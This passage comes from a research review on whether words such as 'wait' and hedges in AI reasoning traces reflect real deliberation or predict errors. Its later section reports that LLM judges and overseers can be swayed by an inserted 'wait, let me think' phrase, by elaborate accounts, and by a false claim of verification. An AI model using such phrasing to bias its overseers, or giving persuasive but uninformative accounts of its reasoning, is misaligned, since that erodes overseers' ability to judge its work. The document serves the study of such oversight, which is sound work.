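A model could also write more deliberation without changing its action. When steering failed to prevent Qwen3-4B's tool calls on When2Call, its reasoning still grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. The judges agreed on 46 of these cases and attributed 19 of those to additional hedging and re-evaluation without new information.

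These experiments don't prove that the model decides before it reasons. Whether a tool suits a request depends largely on the request, so a probe could predict the outcome by detecting a good match before the model has decided. The researchers also applied the steering throughout the reasoning, so they may have changed decisions the model was making as it reasoned. The results show that the same direction helps predict the outcome before the reasoning starts and influences it when amplified.

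### When a readable answer is not a decision

A probe meant to detect a model's answer can also go wrong by detecting a word the model is about to write. When a model comparing trains is about to write "the 6.15 is too late", its activations must contain what it needs to produce "6.15", even though it is about to reject that train.

Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), using puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the model's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next candidate the model would name, and another of the same design to predict its final answer.

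| Model | Next candidate named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote its final answer in its conclusion, a probe could predict that answer no better than chance. One token before, it was right 85.7% of the time. A probe that scores well only just before the answer appears may have detected the next word rather than a decision.

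Han and colleagues also found the reverse on ordinary MMLU questions, when they gave Qwen3-8B's activations to a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, which uses the whole trace so far. The final answer was much easier to read than the next letter. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat simple guessing by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23.0. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so the probe was not solving the questions itself. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly.

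The critique does little to weaken the finding that easy answers can be read early in a trace. The model is usually not about to write its answer at that point, and forced answering gave similar results without a probe. The timing results in *Reasoning Theater* are more vulnerable to the critique. If a model is about to write "Wait, maybe it's C", the probe's prediction may shift towards C because the model is about to write that letter, and this would look like a change of mind.

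This objection applies less to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, which locates the boundary with forced answers and uses probes only afterwards, to detect it with less computation. But forced answers have a similar limit. They show what the model would say if it had to stop, and Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the forcing phrase itself pushes the model to commit. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, the probe works before any reasoning, so it is unlikely to be detecting an upcoming mention of a candidate. A more serious possibility is that it detects the match between the tool and the request.

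The weakest step in all three studies is the inference that a model has already decided because its answer can be read from its internal state. A manager may favour one applicant before an interview and hire that person nine times out of ten. An observer can predict her choice well, yet the interview could still be a real test if a bad one would change her mind. Deliberation only requires that the answer could change. To show that a model had stopped deliberating, researchers would have to give it a good reason to change its answer after the supposed decision and see whether it did.

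### A confidence direction that controls backtracking

The strongest evidence that words like "wait" are connected to something inside the model comes from another study published in November. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined three 32-billion-parameter models at the points where they propose an answer. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed it about five to nine times on average. A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one, but only about 2% or less of the last proposals.

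At each proposal, the researchers added the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number the model would give. They used the difference between the average activations for 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence proposals as a *confidence direction* for steering the models.

As expected, the direction changed the model's stated confidence. It also changed the probability of a backtracking word coming next, although the researchers had not used such words to construct the direction.

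| Model | Backtracking word, confidence lowered | Backtracking word, confidence raised | Stated confidence, lowered | Stated confidence, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +36 points | −22 points | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | +42 points | −22 points | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +40 points | −34 points | −5.2 | +0.9 |

The first two columns are in percentage points and the last two are on the 0-to-9 scale. For each outcome, the researchers used the layer and the set of training examples that worked best. Different sets produced very similar directions.

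The effect didn't work in reverse. Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between proposals where the model stopped and proposals where it went on. It controlled backtracking words about equally well but moved stated confidence by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When the researchers translated the directions into the words they favour, the confidence direction in Olmo 3 ran from "flawless" to "questionable", while the low end of the stopping direction favoured words like "However" and "But". Lowering a model's internal confidence can therefore produce a "wait", but the word can also be produced without changing the model's confidence much, and a reader who sees only the word can't tell which happened.

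Steering continuously from a proposal in the middle of a trace had larger effects. Raising confidence shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and about four proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Lowering it added 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. However, a small push toward higher confidence from the start of the reasoning lowered Olmo 3's accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 80.8% to 75.8%, possibly because it made the model overconfident in early steps that needed revising.

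These experiments show what happens when someone changes a model's confidence, but a model may rely less on the same direction when it isn't being steered. Without steering, activations that pointed towards low confidence did correlate with a higher probability of a backtracking word in all three models. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, activations that pointed towards high confidence also correlated with stopping (0.49 and 0.64). The DeepSeek model, which learned from another model's traces, showed no such correlation with stopping. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 had also gone through reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the link, but three models are too few to tell.

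As with the eyewitnesses, a hesitant word can come from low confidence without any weighing of alternatives. Models can also stop for reasons other than confidence. Cheng and colleagues noticed that in some traces the model settled for an answer in unsure wording, along with a remark about how long it had already taken.

### Testing supposed reasoning features

Some researchers have gone further and claimed to find individual components of a model that represent reasoning. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activation from a small selection of *features*. In idealised form, it looks for the feature strengths z that make the following sum as small as possible:

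‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original activation and Wz is the version rebuilt from the features. The first term is the error in the rebuilt version, and the second is a penalty for using features, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Because of this penalty, the network learns to rebuild each activation from only a few of its thousands of features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents, such as computer code or arithmetic.

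To find reasoning features with a sparse autoencoder, researchers typically compare reasoning traces with other text and pick the features that are more active on the traces. But traces also contain more words like "wait" and "let's", so a feature that detects these words would pass the same test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that this is likely because sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on active features. People and models can phrase a line of reasoning in countless ways, which would take many features to describe, whereas a recurring "wait" needs only one.

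They selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from web text, repeating this for several models, layers and collections of traces. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few, typically three, into unrelated web text. If the feature represented reasoning, adding these words should have had little effect on its activation.

| Model | Features that responded at all | Features that responded strongly |
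|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |

The ranges cover different layers and collections of traces. A rise in activity of at least 0.2 standard deviations counted as a response, and a rise of at least 0.8 counted as a strong response. Of the 1,400 selections in the table, 74% responded, including 44% that responded strongly. The figures for strong responses are more reliable because the lower threshold is generous and the researchers used the best result from several ways of inserting the words.

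Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, write text that contained no reasoning but would activate each feature, and reword reasoning traces so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated it. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", which can introduce an explanation with or without reasoning.

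This was a demanding test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also helped to judge the results. The results are good evidence against treating any single one of these features as a detector of reasoning. The models could still have internal activity specific to reasoning that is spread over many features, which the test could miss because the researchers tested features one at a time.

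## How well the words predict right and wrong answers

The word "wait" could help a reader find mistakes as long as it appears more often when something is wrong. The reader doesn't need to know what happened inside the model when it wrote the word, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without knowing what caused the fever.

### Planting a mistake

Kou and colleagues measured this with their pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error. In a made-up example, one version ends with "7 × 8 = 56" and the other with "7 × 8 = 54". The versions differ only in the error, so a consistent difference in how often a revision marker appears in the next two sentences must come from the error.

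The *hit rate*, HR, is how often the marker follows a text with an error. The *false-alarm rate*, FA, is how often it follows a text without one. Two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, combine these rates:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and it is 0 when the two rates are equal. The criterion c measures how readily the marker appears, and it falls as the marker becomes more common. A model that wrote "wait" after 90% of errors and 90% of correct steps would have a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28, and the word would not help a reader tell which steps were wrong.

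The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model before and after reinforcement learning. The hit rates for "any revision marker" are calculated from the published d′ and false-alarm rates.

| Marker and model | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| "Wait", after reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
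| Any revision marker, base model | 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| Any revision marker, after reinforcement learning | 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 | 2.1 |

"Wait" is more informative than the whole list of markers, probably because the list includes everyday words such as "but" and "however".

Suppose the trained model writes 1,000 steps and 100 of them contain an error. "Wait" follows 74 of the 100 wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones. A step followed by "wait" therefore has a 24% chance of being wrong (74 of 303), compared with 10% for all steps and just under 4% for steps without a "wait" (26 of 697). So the word is evidence of an error, but about three quarters of the steps it follows are correct.

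With the base model's rates, the same calculation gives a 21% chance of an error with the word and 7% without it. Reinforcement learning therefore did more to make the absence of "wait" a sign of a correct step than to make its presence a sign of an error. If half the steps were wrong instead of a tenth, a "wait" from the trained model would raise the chance of an error to 74%.

These rates probably overstate how well "wait" marks a model's own mistakes. A planted error such as "7 × 8 = 54" is easy to notice because a model that usually multiplies correctly would rarely write it. The model's own mistakes are probably harder to notice, because it gave them a fairly high probability when it wrote them. The test also covers only arithmetic, and a misread question or a false assumption may be much harder to catch.

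The ratio doesn't carry over from one model to another either. In two Olmo models first fine-tuned on traces, reinforcement learning changed the sensitivity of revision markers much less, from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger. Kou and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a marker as a warning should measure it on the exact model version they are using.

### Thinking words in explanations written on request

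Planting errors works well in arithmetic, but many tasks have no single step to corrupt. For these, researchers can compare the words in right and wrong answers. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of school mathematics lessons to GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled what the teacher was doing, such as repeating a student's answer or pressing a student for a reason, and added a short explanation. Educators had already labelled the same lessons, so the researchers could mark 30,300 of the models' labels as right or wrong.

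A classifier that used only the words of the explanation was 81% accurate at predicting whether the label was right. Judging from its published scores, always guessing the more common outcome would have been about 54% accurate. Part of the gain may come from the random split into training and test data. The described procedure includes no step to keep different models' explanations of the same utterance on one side of the split, so the classifier may have recognised some test utterances from its training data.

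Many of the most predictive words were about the lesson. When a model labelled an utterance as restating, "verbatim" in the explanation was associated with a correct label and "clarify" with a wrong one. A teacher who clarifies an answer does more than repeat it, so a careful reader could have found the mistake by comparing the explanation with the label.

The researchers also ran LIWC on the explanations. Causal words were more common in explanations of correct labels (0.18 per 100 words) than of wrong ones (0.12). Hedges and insight words were more common with wrong labels. According to the paper's abstract, faulty explanations were five times more likely to rely on hedging and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". Words of contrast such as "but" and "however" showed no clear difference.

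The difference in causal words is of almost no use for judging a single explanation. For 20-word explanations, those rates amount to one causal word in every 28 explanations of correct labels and one in every 42 explanations of wrong ones. Finding a causal word such as "because" would raise an even chance of a correct label to about 60%, but very few explanations would contain one. The absence of causal words would leave the chance almost unchanged.

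Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the insight words as "performative reasoning", in which a model without a clear argument describes its own thinking instead. Their data provide little support for this interpretation, because the models were prompted to explain each label concisely and were not reasoning aloud. The researchers describe these explanations as justifications that may not reflect how the model chose the label.

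The words about thinking in these explanations also often refer to someone other than the model. One explanation of a wrong label describes the teacher as "eliciting explanation of their thinking", meaning the students' thinking. In an explanation of a correct label, the insight word "know" comes from the teacher's question "How do you know". None of the 14 explanations that illustrate the results contains "I think" or "I realize".

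The same problem affects the hedges. As an example of uncertainty appearing in a wrong explanation, the researchers quote one in which Gemini describes a teacher rephrasing a student's question and making clear that a measurement of a floating object "might not be the whole volume". This "might" is about the measurement and doesn't express doubt about the label. The explanation also contains "because", which is supposed to signal a correct label. LIWC can't make these distinctions, since it ignores context in models' texts as it does in people's.

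A simpler explanation is that insight words are common in descriptions of certain teaching moves. When a teacher asks students to share their thoughts, a model may label this as pressing for reasoning, even though the teacher did not ask them for reasons. "Thinking" would then appear in many wrong explanations because they describe the lesson. To test for performative reasoning, researchers would have to count only words that refer to the model's own thinking, and compare how often they appear with right and wrong labels for the same teaching move.

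### Hedges in direct answers

Hedges are easier to interpret in answers to factual questions, because the doubt in "I think it was 1912" can hardly be anyone's but the model's. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

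The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. A hedge is therefore a reason to check an answer, but a reader who checked only hedged answers would miss about three quarters of the mistakes.

Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarise how well a warning sign such as hedging separates wrong answers from right ones. For hedging, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

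With the rates above, the wrong answer alone is hedged in 22% of pairs and the right answer alone in 8%. The other 70% are ties, of which the coin wins half, so we would win about 57% of our bets. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, using a code that also separates very assertive answers from ordinary ones. For any sign that is either present or absent, the general formula is

AUROC = ½ + (HR − FA)/2

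In the planted-error test, this gives 0.74 for "wait" after reinforcement learning. "Wait" was therefore the better warning, although marking arithmetic slips is an easier task.

Hedges did not reliably show when the models were guessing at a detail missing from the question. When a detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed what the question meant. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on clear questions to 52.0% on these, yet they hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

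The test conditions may have discouraged hedging, because the instructions asked for concise answers and the reasoning models used their lowest reasoning setting. Hedges were also hard to identify. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

Some hedges might predict correctness better than others. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases, then gave each answer the probability that people attach to its phrase. These scores predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where AUROC fell below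 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to have more confident phrases than right ones.

Duan and colleagues therefore developed a method that assigns each phrase a confidence value based on a model's own record of right and wrong answers. These values are useful only if they stay the same when the task changes. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether they do, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question several more times. For example, if two of ten new answers contradicted the sentence, the confidence was 0.8. A phrase's value was the average confidence in the sentences that contained it.

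On new questions from the same set, a phrase's value was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On questions from a different set, it was off by 0.12 to 0.29. In Qwen3-32B, the rankings of phrases from different sets correlated at 0.88, but at only 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences without a hedge. Most of the stability in the rankings therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and a reader has little reason to trust a model's "probably" more than its "perhaps". Liu and Cohan measured consistency rather than correctness, though, and a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

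### Hedges and checks in reasoning traces

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) examines hedging words in reasoning traces. According to a summary in *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026), accuracy was up to 40% lower in relative terms when traces contained these words. A 40% drop would take an accuracy of 50% down to 30%. Pandey and colleagues write that the words "reduce" accuracy, but the correlation doesn't show this, because hard questions could lead to both hedges and mistakes.

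Their own method also counts checks, on the theory that a doubt matters less if the model follows it up. For a trace T with h(T) hedges and v(T) expressions of checking, such as "let me check" or "substitute back", they calculate a hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR(T) = h(T) / (v(T) + 1)

The method gives each trace a score, and a higher score predicts a wrong answer. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, and one with six hedges and five checks scores 1. The method builds a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, because models express doubt differently. According to Kou and colleagues, the published list doesn't include "wait".

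Pandey and colleagues tested the ratio on seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. For three of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), they had only summaries of the reasoning because the companies don't release the full traces. The table gives average AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right. "Stated confidence" is a percentage the model gave with its answer.

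| Predictor | Full traces | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.696 |
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| Ratio and stated confidence (SELFDOUBT) | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

On full traces, the ratio predicted right and wrong answers clearly better than length did. On summaries the two did equally well, perhaps because summarising removes many of the hedges. Combining the ratio with stated confidence gave the best average, but across all the tests its advantage over combining length with stated confidence was small enough to be due to chance.

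About a quarter of all traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of these led to a right answer, compared with roughly 80% of all traces. By these figures, the share of traces without hedges was about six times as high among right answers as among wrong ones, a much higher ratio than for any other marker in this comparison.

However, 838 of these 1,384 traces were summaries, so the missing hedges may reflect the summariser's style. Pooling the models also inflates the ratio if the most accurate models hedge least. Claude produced the most hedge-free traces, and 98.1% of them were right. Gemini produced only seven, and four were right. Pandey and colleagues checked the 54 wrong answers by hand and blamed 46 on faulty or ambiguous questions and grading, which would raise accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they don't describe a similar review of the answers graded as right, so this correction could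 only raise the figure.

A trace may also lack hedges simply because it is short. Suppose a model hedges at random, once every 500 words on average. A 250-word trace would then have a 61% chance of containing no hedge, while a 2,500-word trace would have less than a 1% chance. If easy questions get short traces, hedge-free traces would mostly have right answers even though the hedges were random.

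*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* compares right and wrong traces, adjusting for their length, the problem and the model. On abstract grid puzzles, wrong traces still had 0.44 more hedges (which in this study include "wait") per 1,000 characters, or about four more in a trace of 10,000 characters. On another task, wrong traces also had more hedges, but the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. Self-corrections such as "scratch that" showed no clear difference on either task. Hedges can therefore help predict whether an answer is wrong, beyond what length and difficulty predict, at least on some tasks.

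### Verdicts on single steps

Counting words over a whole trace ignores what each doubt was about. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided traces into small steps and linked each reflection to the step it was about. They sorted the reflections into positive ("Looks good"), uncertain ("but I am not sure") and negative, which reject or doubt the step. They used another language model to judge whether each step was correct, and gave it only the earlier steps on which that step depended, so that later reflections couldn't influence the judgment.

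The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS 120B on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Reflection on the step | Steps that were correct |
|---|---|
| Positive | 78.1% |
| Uncertain | 66.2% |
| Negative | 45.6% |

Steps that the models labeled with words of rejection or doubt were wrong two and a half times as often as steps they labeled with words of approval, so these words help predict errors. They are still unreliable, because over a fifth of the approved steps were wrong and nearly half of the rejected or doubted steps were right.

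Explicit corrections show a similar pattern. When a model replaced an earlier statement, 84% of the replacements were correct, but 64% of the originals were also correct. Some of these cases may come from errors by the automatic judge or by the model that linked the steps. On traces that people had annotated, the automatic linking scored only 0.646 out of 1.

A wrong step also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In the same traces, 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% contributed to a right answer, and only 14.4% contributed to a wrong one. "Wait" can therefore be good evidence of an error in the line above without telling us much about the answer. If the model goes on to repair the error, the word may even be evidence that the answer is right.

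### Trace length as a simpler predictor

Measuring the length of a trace doesn't require a word list. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on all four tests. Right and wrong traces still overlapped a great deal in length, so a long trace can easily be right.

Answer length sometimes predicts errors better than any of the word counts above. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs for length between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models on the competition problems of MATH-500. The researchers had expected length to be more informative in models trained to reason, but it predicted errors equally well in the others. The best result came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no such training. A long answer thus seems to indicate a hard problem, whether or not the model has learned to write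 reflections.

How well the measure predicts right and wrong answers depends on the test. When the researchers calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to another, AUROC fell for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. Of the signals they measured, length transferred least well.

The relationship can even reverse. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested how well models work out causes and effects from real documents. Most did slightly better when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 out of 1 on the quarter of tasks with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. The effect was weak. The correlation was significant for only two models, and was below 0.2 for both. Longer traces may go with better scores on this task because a model that stops early will miss some of the causes.

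Anyone who uses counts of hedges or "waits" to predict errors should check whether they predict better than output length on the same questions. If they don't, the words may only be another sign that the problem was hard.

### Why predicting an error is different from showing deliberation

A hedge can predict errors even if the model never weighed the particular answer. A model might learn from human writing that people hedge about tax law and state arithmetic plainly. Suppose it writes "perhaps" in all of its 100 answers about tax, of which 40 are wrong, and in none of its 100 answers about arithmetic, of which 5 are wrong. The word would then appear in 89% of wrong answers and 39% of right ones, giving an AUROC of 0.75. That is as good as the hedge-to-verify ratio, although the model hedges by subject alone. Within tax law, "perhaps" can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones because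 it appears in all of them.

The planted-error test rules out this explanation, because both versions of a text pose the same problem. The extra "waits" must be a response to the error itself, so something in the model's computation distinguishes the wrong step from the right one. This is the best evidence in the comparison that a marker appears in response to a reason for doubt. But the model may simply have learned that "wait" tends to follow unusual strings of text, such as "7 × 8 = 54".

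To deliberate, the model would also have to act on the error, for instance by working out the product again and replacing 54 with 56 if the results differ. The test ends at the word, so it doesn't record whether this happens. Kou and colleagues tested whether the word itself leads to a revision by inserting "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after correct steps. In the trained Olmo 3 model, another language model counted revisions in 20.8% of the continuations after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". However, this judge caught only about a quarter of the revisions that people found in a sample of continuations. A second measure, which looked for changed numbers, failed a validation check, and the researchers call the experiment inconclusive.

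Words of self-reflection can also accompany deliberation without predicting errors. For example, a model might write "let me check" after every step and repair every error it finds. The phrase would appear in every answer, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio for errors would be 1, even though each check could change the answer.

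## How to judge reasoning from a transcript

A reader with a single transcript can't plant errors in it or measure the model's activations. Sometimes that reader is another language model. Developers use models as judges to pick the better of two answers, and as overseers to accept or reject another model's work. Text that looks like careful thought can mislead these models into judging the work too favorably or too harshly.

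### Automated judges and overseers

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked five models to pick the better answer from pairs that people had already compared. DeepSeek's models tended to favour whichever answer came second. The researchers suspected that these models treated the first answer as intermediate reasoning and the second as a conclusion. They therefore inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers, and the preference for the second grew stronger.

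The table shows how large the preference was in four of the models without the phrase, averaged over four sets of answers.

| Judge | Correct when the better answer came first (%) | Correct when it came second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | 69 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 |

The researchers call this a "superficial reflection bias" of reasoning models. But DeepSeek-V3, which they chose as a model without special reasoning abilities, had by far the strongest preference. They suggest that DeepSeek's models share training data that causes this preference.

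The inserted phrase can also signal a correction. When someone gives an answer, says "wait, let me think about it" and gives another, they have usually changed their mind, so a judge could reasonably take the second answer as the intended one. A fairer test would put the phrase inside one of the answers, sometimes the better one and sometimes the worse.

Asking the judges to reflect on their own bias made it worse on the one set of human preferences where the researchers tried this. The five judges were already 4 points more accurate on average when the better answer came second, and the instruction widened the gap to 9 points.

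Reasoning that appears careful can also make automated readers too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the models always had a customer review that revealed it. For each recommendation, the researchers varied the account of how an assistant had reached its choice, and whether the reviews named the restaurants they described. In the most elaborate account, the assistant went through the criteria one by one and claimed to have double-checked one of them.

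In 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, even when the account included a false claim that the broken criterion had been verified. But they rejected 60% of the good recommendations that came with the most elaborate account, compared with 39% of those that came with no account. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity hardly changed, but their response criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58.

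Some of these mistakes happened because the reviews in this part of the experiment didn't name the restaurant they described. The overseers mentioned this problem in about 60% of the reasons they gave for rejecting good recommendations. Adding the names reduced the mistakes, but elaborate accounts still made three of the models reject more good recommendations.

| Overseer | Good work rejected, reviews without names (%) | Good work rejected, reviews with names (%) |
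|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58 → 96 | 25 → 65 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53 → 75 | 26 → 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 → 58 | 5 → 30 |

The arrows run from no account to the most elaborate one. Two Claude models also rejected somewhat more good work when the reviews lacked names, but those increases were small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's stated confidence was not a useful warning sign, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

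These results are compatible with the findings about judges because the tasks differed. The judges chose the answers they preferred, while the overseers had evidence to test each claim against. A detailed account gave the overseers more claims to test, and some treated any claim they couldn't confirm as a reason to reject. The experiment covers only 19 tasks and doesn't show whether an elaborate account would hide an error that the available evidence doesn't expose.

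Researchers also use models to count reflections, and these counts can be wrong about even the direction of a change. Kou and colleagues compared two automated judges with a panel of experts on 60 sentences that Olmo 3 wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of sentences that each judge and the panel identified as revisions, weighted to correct for the sampling method.

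| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| First automated judge | 26.0 | 12.9 |
| Second automated judge | 1.5 | 12.9 |

The first judge's labels imply that training halved the rate of revisions, but the experts found that it rose about twelvefold. Yet this judge's agreement with the experts was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, not much below the second judge's 0.71. The trend was so wrong because the judge's mistakes were concentrated in the earlier model's outputs, where it marked many revisions that the experts did not. The sample is small, but it shows that a judge can agree fairly well with experts overall and still get a change between models badly wrong.

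### Human readers

People can also respond to the form of a reason without examining its content. In the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 experiment, someone asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real one when the job was small, but stopped helping when the job was larger. The experiment measured whether people would do a favour, not how they judged an argument, but a reader with little at stake might similarly accept a "because" in a transcript without checking what follows it.

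In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how traces affect people who can't easily solve the problem. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each person saw one of five kinds of supporting text and earned a bonus for judging correctly whether the answers were right. The rates below for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

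| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 53 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 76 | 55 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 65 | 52 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60.4 |

The paper's abstract calls traces "persuasive but not informative". The figures support a milder conclusion, because people with a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only about 2 points more of the wrong ones. Accepted answers were most often wrong when people had no supporting text (47.3%, against 41.9% with a trace). Still, people with a trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the arguments for and against an answer made people noticeably more likely to reject it when it was wrong. Each group made only about 200 judgments,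 so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Readers may not know which format best helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people read solutions in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. Some solutions contained one planted error. People preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also marked more correct solutions as wrong, and reported high trust but little willingness to check.

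People are also poor at judging how one sentence in a trace affects another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from traces and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. They asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

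One of their questions shows why the task is so hard. A model is working out how far James runs in a week and writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", without which the model would have started a different sentence. Most readers would reasonably look for the sentence that supplies the number. Because the researchers measured only changes in the next sentence, the test shows that people can't predict that sentence from the logic of the text, but not that they misjudge what the final answer depends on.

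### What to look for in a check

The text after "wait" is usually more informative than the word itself. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning into 17 categories, mostly with the help of another model. Four of the categories are kinds of reflection:

- self-monitoring, which looks back over the work for errors
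- causal attribution, which identifies why something went wrong or right
- counterfactual thinking, which considers what would have happened under other conditions
- strategy regulation, which changes the approach as a result.

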